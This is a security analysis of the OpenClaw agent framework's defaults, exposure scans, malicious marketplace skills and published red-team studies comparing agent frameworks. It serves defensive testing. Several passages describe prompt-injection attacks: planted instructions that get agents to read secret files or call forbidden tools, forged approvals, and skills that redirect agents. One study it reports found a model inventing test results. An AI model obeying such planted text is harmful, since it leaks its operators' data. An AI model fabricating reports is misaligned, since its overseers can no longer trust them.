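The program changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw three days later. Until the second name change, an operator could run it with no login. Version 2026.1.29 removed that mode and required a token or password, except for people connecting through Tailscale, according to the release note that Cruz quotes. The release feed of OpenClaw (2026) dates this version to 30 January and also lists stronger warnings during setup. The new rule did not require a strong password, and OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" when Cruz tried it.

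Several gaps in the login remained. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) records that versions before 2026.2.2 could skip the device identity check if a login token was present, without confirming that the token was valid. According to the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, a fallback that had let local connections in automatically began to require the configured token at the end of March. OSV's *OpenClaw's Gateway Control UI bootstrap config required Gateway auth* describes configuration details that anyone could read without logging in until version 2026.4.22. In May, *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.5* added an approval step for devices that join with a setup code.

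By then the documented defaults were sound. The Gateway refuses connections if the operator hasn't configured a login, and setup generates a token even for loopback. The Gateway no longer treats a request as local if it comes through a proxy that the operator hasn't listed as trusted. For a listed proxy, it uses the original sender's address, which the proxy passes on. "allowInsecureAuth" now affects only connections from the same machine, and turning off the identity check completely requires a second setting whose name starts with "dangerously". However, a login mode called "none", which was removed in January, is back in the May documentation for use behind a private network entrance.

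OpenClaw also began sharing less information on local networks. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026), a study from the last week of January, found that installations often announced the machine's name, file paths and remote-login port to every device nearby. In May, the default was a minimal announcement that omitted the paths and the port.

The project did not tighten command execution in the same way. The May documentation warns operators not to assume that commands still go to the sandbox, because the setting for where they run "now defaults to auto". When the sandbox is off, "auto" runs commands on the host. If an operator explicitly requests the sandbox while it's off, OpenClaw returns an error and the command doesn't run.

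Once the sandbox is on, its defaults are good. Each agent gets a separate sandbox that excludes its normal workspace. If an operator enables approvals, each one covers one exact command and, where possible, the script it would run. If OpenClaw can't identify a single script file, it refuses the command. This solves part of the "python3 setup.py" problem from the previous section.

OpenClaw also has a built-in check, "openclaw security audit", which SecurityScorecard recommended in February. It looks for an exposed Gateway, weak tokens, loose file permissions, and chat groups open to anyone when the agent has powerful tools. The "--fix" option makes a few repairs, such as restricting open groups and tightening permissions, but doesn't turn on the sandbox or approvals. The audit also flags that commands run without restriction, but the documentation describes this as a warning about posture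 and states that the maintainers chose that default. An operator who clears every other finding can still leave the agent free to run commands on the host.

| Setting | January–February 2026 | 3 May 2026 | After version 2.0, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Loopback, most probably | Loopback | Loopback, judging by the index of the documentation |
| Login | Optional before 2026.1.29, then a token or password | Required; setup generates a token | Not established |
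| Sandbox | Available; default not established | Off | Off |
| Approval of host commands | Not established | Off | Not established |
| Security audit | Available | Available, with limited repairs | Available, with limited repairs |

### Why a paper could call OpenClaw closed

Wang and colleagues' survey, which sorted products by default stance, put OpenClaw in the tiered group because its agent layer denies actions while tools inside the sandbox stay available. The survey describes April 2026, but documentation stored on 3 May describes an agent that runs host commands freely and has no sandbox unless someone adds one. The two accounts are so close in time that a policy change probably doesn't explain the difference.

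OpenClaw denies a good deal by default, including unknown senders, changes to its configuration, and browser visits to internal network addresses. A reader who focused on those settings could reasonably call the agent layer closed. The documentation also provides a "hardened baseline" configuration for operators to copy, which denies shell commands and file tools. It describes the baseline as disabling them "by default", but a new installation does not disable them.

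The label may instead describe a research version with added approvals, because the paper's entry for OpenClaw's boundaries cites the same source as a separate academic entry called "OpenClaw HITL" ("human in the loop"). Whichever explanation is right, the label isn't a reliable guide to how a fresh installation handles shell commands, since OpenClaw allows them by default.

### What the internet scans counted

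Companies that scan the internet began counting OpenClaw installations in late January. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* mentions an early scan by an X user that found 954 installations with an open Gateway port, many of them without a login. The larger counts that followed differ partly because OpenClaw was spreading fast and partly because the scanners counted different things.

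| Scanner | When | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 | Control pages titled with either of the two older names |
| Bitsight (Cruz) | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Distinct installations seen on any day, on the default port |
| SecurityScorecard | First 24 hours of its scan, published 9 February | 40,214 | Installations identified by the program's browser icon |
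| SecurityScorecard, as reported in the press | February | More than 135,000 | Installations found by the time of the article |

Censys' figure is a snapshot from the day after the renaming. It leaves out pages that already carried the name OpenClaw, but there can't have been many by then. Cruz's figure is a running total over 13 days, so it still includes people who tried OpenClaw for an afternoon and deleted it. It leaves out anyone who had moved OpenClaw to another port.

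SecurityScorecard's first search, by page title, found 24,034 installations. Its search by icon raised this to 40,214, but only 23,505 of those showed an active control page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the 40,214 installations shared 28,663 network addresses, so the total is not a count of machines or owners. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* covered the research on 9 February 2026.

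The best-known figure, more than 135,000 exposed instances, comes from a press article, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, which attributes it to SecurityScorecard's team. The company's own articles report only a little over 40,000, though they refer readers to a dashboard that updated every 15 minutes. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* confirms that the count kept rising after the first day and explains that people were installing OpenClaw faster than others were securing it. The count may have reached 135,000, but this is the weakest of the four figures because there is no description of the method behind it.

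None of these scans logged in, so they measured only how many installations were visible. Censys found that most of those it could reach required a token. To get into a visible installation, an attacker would also need a weak token, a flaw in the installed version, or an operator who had disabled the checks.

SecurityScorecard's estimates of how many installations were vulnerable vary widely. Its report flags 35.4% as open to an attacker taking over the machine, while Infosecurity Magazine, reporting the same research, gives 63% as vulnerable. Another 78% figure counts installations whose page title still had one of the older names, which suggests they lacked the release that introduced the new name and fixed three serious flaws. Updates to the live data and different definitions could explain the spread. An outdated version doesn't show that an attack would succeed. The best known of the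 three flaws let an attacker steal a login token if the operator clicked a malicious link, so finding the installation was not enough.

The same flaw was exploitable even on installations that listened only on loopback, so being undetectable by scans did not guarantee safety.

The report's figures on past breaches need even more care. It links 53,300 exposed installations to earlier breaches but counts only 40,214 in total, so the two numbers must come from different times. A link also means only that the organisation hosting the installation had appeared in breach records before, which will be true of nearly any large cloud company.

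Later counts are also hard to compare. A personal post on longform.social cites a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March. That is nearly three times Censys' own January figure, although Censys may have changed its method in between. The post instead reports a fall of about 53% from SecurityScorecard's 135,000, but the two companies use different methods.

How soon strangers start probing matters more to an operator than the exact total. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's default port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors ignored the model and tried the Gateway's commands directly, with requests that matched OpenClaw's code.

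### Skills from strangers

OpenClaw learns new tasks from skills, which are folders containing written instructions and often code. Operators can download them from a public marketplace, ClawHub. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that a group called OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills there, uploaded over a few days. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them.

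ClawHub's rules for publishers didn't stop these uploads. In late January, Cisco's AI security team had tested a third-party skill, found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge, and criticised the marketplace for not vetting submissions adequately. A skill's listing on ClawHub therefore didn't show that anyone had examined it.

Since version 2026.3.31-beta.1, OpenClaw has scanned plugins, and the extra software that skills depend on, before installing them. It blocks the installation if the scan finds something critical or fails to run. Operators can override the block with "--dangerously-force-unsafe-install", which the maintainers intend for false alarms.

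The scan has limits. OpenClaw's documentation describes downloading a skill from ClawHub as a separate process, so a clean scan of the dependencies doesn't mean the skill is approved. A scanner that looks for dangerous code may also miss harmful written instructions, since those are ordinary sentences addressed to the model. And skills can change after installation. OpenClaw picks up an edited instruction file the next time the agent acts, so anyone who can write to the folder can redirect the agent.

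The documentation advises treating skill folders as trusted code and restricting who can modify them. For most people, that means installing very few skills, reading each one's instruction file first, and sandboxing the agent that uses them. The sandbox is off by default, so a malicious skill on a standard installation has direct access to the host.

### China's restrictions

In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks from using OpenClaw, including on office computers. They cited its energy use and security concerns such as leaked data and unauthorised deletion. But at about the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres were announcing support for an OpenClaw industry.

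An office computer is a poor fit for OpenClaw's trust model even if only one employee uses the assistant. The employee can reach internal systems, colleagues' documents and customers' records, and those colleagues and customers never agreed to trust the assistant. Banks elsewhere have the same problem, whether or not they are under a government order. OpenClaw's documentation allows a company team to share an assistant if the team uses it strictly for business, on a dedicated machine, with accounts created for the purpose. A ban is simpler to enforce than those conditions, which an employer can't verify by looking at a list of installed software.

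### Version 2.0 and its critics

The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the project, released version 2.0 (formally 2026.8.1) on 30 August 2026. The new version installs faster, has a redesigned interface and adds shared cloud sessions, in which several people work with the same agent. ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw 2.0 Update Enhances Security Controls Amid Scrutiny* (2026) lists better handling of secrets and stronger isolation among the changes, and counts 933 contributors to the release.

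The Register, a technology news site, published a scathing review the next day. It objected that shared sessions have no security boundaries at the network or file-system level, that OpenClaw's Secret Store keeps passwords and keys unencrypted on disk, and that operators still have to turn on the sandbox themselves. It concluded that the release made OpenClaw available to many more people without making it secure by default.

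The project's revised documentation, in a copy from 21 September, widens the trust boundary for shared sessions from one operator to "a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other". Mutually hostile users still need separate Gateways and credentials. The project thus answers The Register's point about boundaries by declaring that people inside a session don't need any. This is consistent, and may be acceptable for a small team, but it makes the original weakness worse, because trusting colleagues doesn't mean trusting everything they forward. If five people share a session, planted text can arrive through any of their inboxes, and a single successful attack reaches whatever the shared agent can reach.

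The complaint about encryption is the least serious. A service that restarts by itself must unlock its own secrets, so the key is usually stored on the same machine, and encryption would do little against a command that the agent runs under its own account. It would still protect the secrets on a stolen disk or in a copied backup, which is why the earlier documentation recommended encrypting the whole disk.

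The most important criticism concerns the sandbox, because the original reasoning for its default no longer fits the program's intended users. In the first weeks, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, wrote that most people without a technical background shouldn't install it and that he knew about its "sharp edges". An open default is easier to defend in an unfinished program for enthusiasts who have read the warnings, but version 2.0 aimed to make installation easy for everyone else. Those users are less likely to find the sandbox setting and more likely to run OpenClaw on the computer that holds their photographs and bank statements.

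Turning the sandbox on by default would have drawbacks. The default sandbox needs Docker, which many of the new users don't have, and an assistant confined to an empty workspace can't tidy the downloads folder or edit last year's accounts. Some people would soon switch it off. As a workable compromise, setup could prompt users to choose where commands run, as it already does for the network address, and recommend the sandbox to anyone who connects a mailbox or a browser. NanoClaw, a smaller rival, is designed to run its agents in containers, so a personal assistant can evidently work that way.

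Until the default changes, anyone installing version 2.0 should give the assistant its own machine or system account, turn on the sandbox for every session, and bind the Gateway to loopback before the first message. They can connect a mailbox later, once it's clear how the assistant handles text from strangers.

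## Checking what a configuration really allows

Editing OpenClaw's configuration to turn on its sandbox has no effect if the installed release uses another name for the setting or if an environment variable overrides it. The same is true of every other choice described so far, so a builder has to check the running system. Each check below relies on the ones before it, so a builder should run them in order, on a test machine with dummy accounts and fake passwords.

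### Fixing the version and reading the defaults

The first step is to record the exact version of everything that can change a default: the framework, its add-on packages, the container image, the MCP servers and the model. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this well, listing three version numbers for LangChain alone (1.2.17 for the main package, 1.3.2 for its core and 1.2.1 for its OpenAI connector). This step has failed if two people follow the same installation instructions and get different versions, usually because the instructions ask for the latest release. The same problem can occur with models when a provider uses one name for whichever version is newest.

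Next, the builder looks up each default in both the documentation and the installed code, then has the application print the value it is using. The application must print it on the machine where the system will run, because only there can the builder catch a stray environment variable like AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER. The check fails if the printed value contradicts the documentation or if nobody on the team can trace it to a line of code or a setting.

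Reading a framework's feature list is a poor substitute for checking what its configuration allows. Lazer and colleagues point out that a framework can support approvals or tool restrictions without enforcing them automatically, and that an agent's name or session number doesn't prove who is making a request.

### Listing what the agents can reach

The third step is to print the list of tools that each agent's model receives and note what each one can read, change and send, and with whose permissions. The check fails if the list contains a tool that nobody knowingly registered, such as Semantic Kernel's download helper, or a function that can do more than its description suggests.

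Scanners can automate some of this work for MCP servers. *mcp-sec-audit*, the tool presented in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), reads a server's code and tool descriptions before deployment and reports what the tools can do. Agent Audit, a scanner by Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), can connect to a running server, list its tools and look for suspicious instructions in their descriptions without running the tools. SandScope, described by Tan, Hao and Singer (2026) in *MCP-SandboxScan*, runs the tools under controlled conditions. It records which data from files and environment variables ends up in the text the model sees, and separately lists the capabilities the server declares. This check would flag, for example, a currency converter that reads environment variables, even if its description looked accurate.

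Tools also need checking in combination, because each can look ordinary when listed alone. In one of Lazer and colleagues' tests, the agent's authorised task was to summarise a deployment report, but it also had tools for reading files, encoding text and writing reports. A malicious instruction got the agent to read a secret file in all four frameworks tested (LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw), although how far it got with the encoding and writing varied. The combination to look for is an agent that reads text from strangers, can open private data and can send or publish that data.

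### Turning protections off on purpose

The fourth step is to disable each protection in turn, give the system a normal task, and see whether it stops. The builder can stop Docker, remove the login token, disconnect the screen that displays approval requests, or make the permitted folder unavailable. It is worrying if the task finishes as usual, as it would have with CrewAI's old code tool when Docker was missing.

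A harmless marker makes the result easier to read. For example, the generated code can try to create an empty file with a distinctive name in the host's home folder. The tester then looks for the file on the host instead of relying on the agent's report of what happened.

If the model refuses the forbidden action, this test doesn't show whether the protection works. When Lazer and colleagues planted shell commands in a task, the LangChain agent tried to run them and the approval step stopped them. In the other three frameworks, the model ignored the planted commands, so those runs passed without testing any protection. A builder can avoid this problem by replacing the model with a short script that always requests the forbidden action, which a sound protection should block every time.

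Lazer and colleagues also ran two attacks on four multi-agent systems, with and without a check. In one, planted text asked an agent to have a more privileged agent read a protected file. In the other, an outsider's message claimed that a trusted reviewer had already approved an action. Without a check, all four systems complied with both attacks, and with a check none did. Testing both versions shows that the check stopped the attacks, which testing only the protected version would not have shown. But the protected versions included code that the researchers wrote, which someone who installs LangGraph doesn't get. Lazer and colleagues decline to call any of the four frameworks intrinsically safer.

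### What automated auditors find

A scanner can then look for mistakes the team missed. Agent Audit reads Python code, stored credentials and configuration files, including those for MCP servers. It applies 57 rules. One of its main methods is to follow data inside a function to see whether a value from outside reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command. It scans 22,000 lines of code in about a second, so a team can run it on every change.

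Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, so about 13% of its reports were wrong. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, raised no false alarms but found only 10 and 11 of the flaws. Zhang, Nian and Zhao built both the scanner and the benchmark, which probably makes Agent Audit look better than it should. It also doesn't follow data from one function into another, and it checks JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching text patterns, which is a real limitation for OpenClaw because OpenClaw runs on Node.js.

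Like any scanner that only reads code, Agent Audit can't determine whether a running agent would reach a flaw it finds. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) explains that an agent reaches a flaw in an MCP server only if the model selects the vulnerable tool and fills in parameters that carry the attacker's value to the dangerous operation.

AgentLens, by Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests what a configuration allows by attacking the agent. It maps the agent's components, marks suspected weaknesses and existing protections on the map, and looks for routes from places where outside text enters to sensitive operations. A language model then writes a test conversation of up to five turns for each route, and AgentLens runs it and checks whether a violation occurred.

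AgentLens tested 70 routes in five open-source agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code) and confirmed 44 flaws, 12 of which have CVE numbers so far. It took an average of 40 minutes per agent. AgentLens reports only flaws it has triggered, so the 26 unconfirmed routes aren't false alarms in the usual sense. On a separate set of 20 published flaws in OpenClaw 2026.3.8, it found 15 and raised no false alarms. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most two of them when working alone, so AgentLens's result probably didn't come just from the model recalling the published entries.

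Lv and colleagues compared the two auditors on two programs and checked the findings by hand. Agent Audit found 3 real flaws in Aider and none in Langflow, a tool for building agents, while AgentLens found 8 in Aider and 11 in Langflow. They also describe many false positives, including dummy keys in test files that Agent Audit reported as exposed credentials. They have an interest in the comparison, but the example suggests that 13% is too optimistic for ordinary projects.

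Nobody knows how many flaws AgentLens missed in the five agents, and when Lv and colleagues repeated the tests on Aider five times, it confirmed seven or eight flaws depending on the run. Some of the flaws it found can be exploited only if the user cooperates. In the Aider case they describe in detail, the program asks the user before it fetches a web address but never checks whether the address is internal. The test conversation asked Aider to fetch an internal address, so the attack works only if a user is misled into doing the same.

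For a builder, this step fails if the scanner finds a route from outside text to a dangerous operation, or if it reports no problems in code it can't properly parse. Agent Audit uses few enough resources to run first and often, as long as someone has time to sort through its findings. AgentLens makes more sense before a release.

### The AutoGen and CrewAI comparison

The sixth step is to attack the finished system. In the best-known published comparison of this kind, *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (December 2025), Nguyen and Husain built a mock university information system with seven specialised agents, once in AutoGen and once in CrewAI. They ran 13 attack scenarios against each version with each of five models, for a total of 130 cases. The attacks tried to extract the agents' instructions and tool lists, reach internal network addresses, misuse code execution and manipulate a database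 query.

AutoGen's version rejected 52.3% of the attacks, and CrewAI's rejected 30.8%. The totals by model come from the paper, and the percentages for each framework are based on counts from its full list of outcomes.

| Model | Rejected on AutoGen | Rejected on CrewAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 8 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 12 of 26 (46.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 11 of 26 (42.3%) |
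| GPT-4o | 6 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 11 of 26 (42.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 10 of 26 (38.5%) |
| Grok 2 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 26 (38.5%) |
| All models | 34 of 65 (52.3%) | 20 of 65 (30.8%) | 54 of 130 (41.5%) |

The ranking of models means very little, because only two rejections separate first place from last. Grok 2 also ties for the best result on AutoGen but has the worst on CrewAI.

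The gap between frameworks is harder to dismiss. Nguyen and Husain conclude that AutoGen provides stronger baseline security because of its architecture. In their AutoGen version, an agent passes control and the whole conversation to another agent. In their CrewAI version, a central orchestrator assigns subtasks and may summarise the request when it does so. They suggest that AutoGen's agents therefore get more chances to refuse and more context for noticing an attack.

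### Framework, design or chance?

Each combination of attack, model and framework seems to have been run only once, so the difference between the frameworks could be due to chance. They gave different outcomes in 14 of the 65 matched pairs, and AutoGen did better in all 14. These 14 results aren't independent, because ten come from Grok 2 and Nova Pro, and one quirk in how a model works with a framework could affect several attacks at once. If they were independent and the frameworks were equally likely to do better, a result this lopsided in either direction would occur about once in 8,000 tries. Counting each model once, AutoGen did better with all five, and a result that lopsided in either direction would occur by chance one time in 16. Chance alone probably didn't produce the gap, but 21.5 percentage points is a very rough estimate of its size.

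A bigger problem is that the two versions mostly faced different attacks. The paper's appendix describes the prompts as identical across frameworks, but lists separate wordings for 11 of the 13 scenarios. In one scenario, the CrewAI prompt asks the orchestrator about its own tools, while the AutoGen prompt asks about another agent's. On the two scenarios with identical wording, the attack succeeded in 5 of 10 cases on AutoGen and 7 of 10 on CrewAI, and Nova Pro accounts for the whole difference. One of those two is an ordinary request for a student's record rather than an attack, and the paper describes it as a baseline authorisation test.

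The scoring also doesn't distinguish caution from malfunction. An agent that loops without making progress counts as having rejected the attack, which happened particularly with Nova Pro. An agent that attempts something forbidden counts as compromised even if another safeguard blocks it. Grok 2 on CrewAI sometimes invented its results. In one scenario it returned a made-up secret from a file that didn't exist, and the table still lists this as a successful attack.

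The study barely addresses the frameworks' defaults. Builders choose whether to use control handovers in AutoGen or central delegation in CrewAI, where delegation is off by default. Both versions ran generated code in restricted Docker containers, so the frameworks' different defaults for code execution couldn't have affected the outcome. The study's explanation about context and handovers is plausible, but testing it would have required varying the design within one framework, for example by passing CrewAI's specialists the full conversation.

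Other evidence suggests that the choice of framework doesn't have a large effect. Nguyen and Husain report that Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research group whose work they extended, gave AutoGen and CrewAI the same instructions, models and tools and found most of the weaknesses in both. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) tested a restaurant agent in CrewAI and a stock adviser in AutoGen. Each agent's pattern of risks stayed similar across four models, which the paper attributes to agent design and tool integration. Because the task changed along with the framework, this study can't separate their effects either. Its scores also need careful reading, because one model crashed during part of the stock test and scored zero for vulnerabilities there, which looks like perfect security on a chart.

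The results are best read as showing that one particular AutoGen application resisted a set of attacks better than one particular CrewAI application. The models tested are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on 2026 models. Lazer and colleagues come closest, but they left out CrewAI and used gpt-4o-mini, which is also old. The 52% and 31% figures are therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two frameworks.

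### Why a refusal isn't a property of the framework

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, March 2026) shows how much OpenClaw's security depends on the model. The researchers ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw with six models. The scenarios covered disguised commands, access outside the permitted folder, planted instructions, tampered software, resource exhaustion and attempts to gain higher privileges. The researchers then repeated the tests with an extra layer that inspects each tool call and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person's approval.

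| Model | Attacks blocked, OpenClaw alone | With the added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Changing only the model moved the result by 66 percentage points, about three times the gap between AutoGen and CrewAI. The framework contributes very little to a refusal because it only passes along the model's text. A provider can change how readily its model refuses without any change to the framework. Refusals also depend on how an instruction is worded. In Lazer and colleagues' tests, the same agents ignored three versions of a planted instruction, but agents in three of the four frameworks called a forbidden tool when a fourth version presented the call as part of a thorough audit.

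The added layer helped less than the top figure suggests. Without it, attacks got past OpenClaw and its model in 156 of the 282 tests (47 scenarios on six models), and the layer caught 18 of those. It inspects each tool call separately, so it tends to miss attacks spread over several harmless-looking steps. Even 18 may overstate the benefit, because Shan and colleagues have not yet tested the layer with real human approvers, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they were shown.

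The paper's most alarming number, an average defence rate of 17%, applies only to "sandbox escape", a category with three scenarios, and amounts to about 3 blocked tests out of 18. The "sandbox" was a designated folder, and in the tests without the added layer the researchers logged attempts to leave it but deliberately didn't block them. The result therefore doesn't measure the security of OpenClaw's Docker sandbox. It shows that a model won't reliably stay inside a folder when told to, which is a good reason to turn on the real sandbox. The researchers also used OpenClaw's main development branch without naming a release, so an operator can't tell which of the defaults described in the previous section they tested.

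### What a passed test can't show

An agent fails an attack test when something forbidden happens, such as a marker file appearing, a dummy password leaving the machine, or the agent calling a tool it had no reason to use. A pass is harder to interpret. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores separately whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the attack, and whether it still completed the legitimate task. It tested 12 recent models, mainly on OpenClaw, and found that agents that avoided harm had often failed to notice the attack. Such an agent may have passed by luck, for instance because it never opened the poisoned file, and may fail next time.

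The third score helps identify agents that are safe only because they don't work. In Lazer and colleagues' test of false claims planted in a conversation, OpenClaw repeated the claims least often (66.9% of the time, against 92.8% for AutoGen). But it also answered only 61.3% of questions correctly without planted claims, compared with 87.5% to 90.7% for the other three. Some of its apparent resistance may just be a tendency to give wrong answers.

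*AgentCanary* also ran identical tasks on OpenClaw and two other frameworks, Hermes and NanoClaw, using the same judging method. A fair comparison of AutoGen and CrewAI would need at least these two controls.

Attack tests need repeating because models don't behave the same way every time, and a single clean run rules out almost nothing. If an attack fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 clean runs, that limit falls to about 3%. These limits apply only to the wording tested, and a real attacker can try others until one works. Scripted tests of protections are therefore more trustworthy than attack tests. A container with no network access blocks an upload however the attack is worded, so the builder only has to confirm that the container is in place and that no other tool can send the data.

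### After each upgrade

The last step is to repeat the checks whenever the framework, the model, an MCP server or the agents' instructions change. A script can run the quick checks after every change, comparing the version numbers, printed settings and tool list with the saved copies and rerunning the scripted tests. Agent Audit can compare a scan with an earlier one so that the team sees only new findings. The slower attack tests can wait for a new release or a new model.

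The obvious failures are a new tool on the list or a changed default. A less obvious one is a test that no longer tests anything, as happened with the model that crashed and scored zero. Two controls catch this: a legitimate task that must still succeed, and a deliberately unprotected copy of the system, on the test machine, that the attack must still break. If a new model refuses the attack on the unprotected copy too, the team needs a different attack, because the old one no longer reaches the protections it was meant to test.

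## Settling who is responsible for the configuration

When one of these tests fails, someone has to change the setting, and usually several people could have changed it earlier. Who was responsible depends partly on what the project has put in writing and, in the European Union, increasingly on the law.

### What each party can see and change

| Party | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
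| Maintainer | The code, incoming reports of flaws and the reasons for each default, but not who runs the software or on what data | The default in the next release, but nothing in copies people have already installed |
| Builder | The framework's documentation and code, and the application's own tools and instructions | Any setting the framework exposes, and the version the application uses |
| Operator | The running system, its logs, and the accounts and data connected to it | Environment variables, passwords, network access and updates, but often not the code |
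| End user | A chat window or an email | What they write, and whether they use the service at all |

One person can have several of these roles. The freelancer who runs OpenClaw on a laptop is both operator and end user, so they suffer most of the harm if they overlook a setting. Responsibility is harder to settle when different people have these roles. If a builder turns off the Docker option and then leaves, the operator can see that the agents work but may never learn that the agents' code runs on the host. End users have the least control over the configuration, and the data that leaks is often theirs.

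Companies that sell prepared server images can also change a maintainer's default before the software reaches the operator, as may have happened with OpenClaw.

### Two views of who should secure a default

On one view, a framework is a general tool, and whoever deploys it has to secure it. The maintainers can't know whether it will run on a student's empty laptop or next to a hospital's records, and a setting that is harmless in the first case could be dangerous in the second. LangChain takes this view in its security policy, which leaves it to developers to limit permissions, choose read-only credentials and consider a container, and suggests that they consult their company's security team.

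Supporters of this view also point out that many maintainers give their code away and never meet its users. If maintainers were held responsible for every use, some would stop publishing. Only the operator can act on a running system, so when a maintainer corrects a default, the fix doesn't reach a company that never upgrades.

The other view is that maintainers are responsible for the defaults they set, because their choice reaches everyone who never changes it. They also know the risks best, since they wrote the code and receive reports of its flaws, and they can fix the problem with far less work. If 5,000 teams each need an hour to find and correct one bad default, that takes 5,000 hours, while the maintainers might need a week. Many of those teams won't spend the hour, because they don't know the setting exists. Microsoft gave much the same reason for moving AutoGen's code into a container,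 saying that new users could easily overlook the risk.

The two views conflict less when the settings are considered separately. Only the operator knows which mailbox the agents can open and what its password permits, so the first view is right about credentials and data. It is much weaker on defaults, which the maintainers choose knowing that some people will never change them. The maintainers can't know how everyone will use a library, so no default will suit everyone, but that doesn't justify choosing a permissive one. A default that is too loose may harm a customer who had no say in it, while one that is too strict gives the builder an error message.

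A strict default also makes responsibility easier to trace, because turning off a protection is a visible decision for which the builder can fairly be held accountable.

### Where projects draw the line in writing

Maintainers use security policies to tell researchers which reports they will act on. The policies also show which problems the maintainers consider someone else's responsibility.

OpenClaw has the most explicit policy of the projects covered here. Its May documentation lists, under "Not vulnerabilities by design", the kinds of reports that the maintainers usually close without action. These include attacks that use only prompt injection, unless the attacker also gets past a login, a sandbox or a policy. OpenClaw classifies a model reading quoted text from an unapproved sender as a "hardening finding", a milder category. According to a March copy of the project's security policy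 on an unofficial mirror, OpenClaw also excludes public internet exposure and "Using OpenClaw in ways that the docs recommend not to".

There are good reasons for such a list. Popular projects receive many reports from people who have made a model say something odd, and investigating them all leaves maintainers less time for real flaws in the login. Prompt injection is also a weakness of the models, which OpenClaw's maintainers can't fix.

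When the sandbox and approvals are left off, as they are by default, a planted instruction that runs a command on the host bypasses neither, so this counts as expected behaviour under the policy. The same command would count as a vulnerability if it escaped from a sandbox that the operator had turned on. A project can therefore reduce the number of flaws it recognises by shipping fewer protections, which makes a short list of known vulnerabilities a poor sign of safety.

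LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in February 2026, covers LangSmith, its hosted platform, and open-source repositories with roughly 50,000 or more downloads a day. It excludes repositories not meant for production, such as "langchain-experimental". According to an undated summary of a LangChain blog post, the company created that package to hold experimental features and components with potential security vulnerabilities. The post's title, "Goodbye CVEs, Hello `langchain_experimental`", suggests that getting rid of CVEs was one of the attractions.

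Moving risky code into a separate package helps builders because they have to install it deliberately and can see from its name what they are getting. But it doesn't make the code safer for someone who copies the installation line from a tutorial. A download threshold measures how many people a flaw could affect, so the policy doesn't cover a small firm that relies on a less popular package, however serious the flaw is.

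Intigriti, which runs LangChain's programme for reporting open-source flaws, lists further exclusions, including flaws that affect only software that no longer gets security updates, and unchecked reports written mainly by AI that lack a working demonstration. These rules are sensible for sorting reports and deciding what to pay for. They don't determine whether a flaw exists or who is liable for it, though people sometimes read "out of scope" that way.

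A label can also help settle who is responsible. Microsoft describes AutoGen Studio as a research prototype, with defaults "tuned for ease of iteration rather than hardened deployment", and tells people to run it only in an isolated environment. Microsoft's security response centre still handled the flaw in AutoGen Studio's MCP route, and the maintainers fixed it, rather than using the label as an excuse. However, someone who opens AutoGen Studio on a colleague's machine may not see the label.

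| Project | What the maintainers have put outside their responsibility | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Prompt injection that bypasses no other protection; public internet exposure; uses the documentation advises against | Documentation and security policy, March and May 2026 |
| LangChain | Repositories not meant for production; permissions and sandboxing, which it leaves to developers | Disclosure policy, February 2026, and security policy, undated |
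| AutoGen Studio | Use outside an isolated development environment | Description as a research prototype, 2026 |
| CrewAI | Strict isolation when Docker is unavailable, until it removed the tool | Reply to a reported flaw, 2026 |
| smolagents | Security isolation by the local interpreter | Statement in the reference documentation |

The last two rows come from statements about a single component. For those projects, and for AutoGen itself, builders should read the security policy in the repository of the release they use.

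### When an outsider calls a documented behaviour a flaw

CrewAI's fall-back from Docker received a CVE number even though CrewAI defended it as documented behaviour. Some of the numbering authorities that issue CVE numbers are independent of the software's publisher, but large companies, including Microsoft, can issue them for their own products. A CVE is therefore an outside judgement only if someone other than the maintainer issued it.

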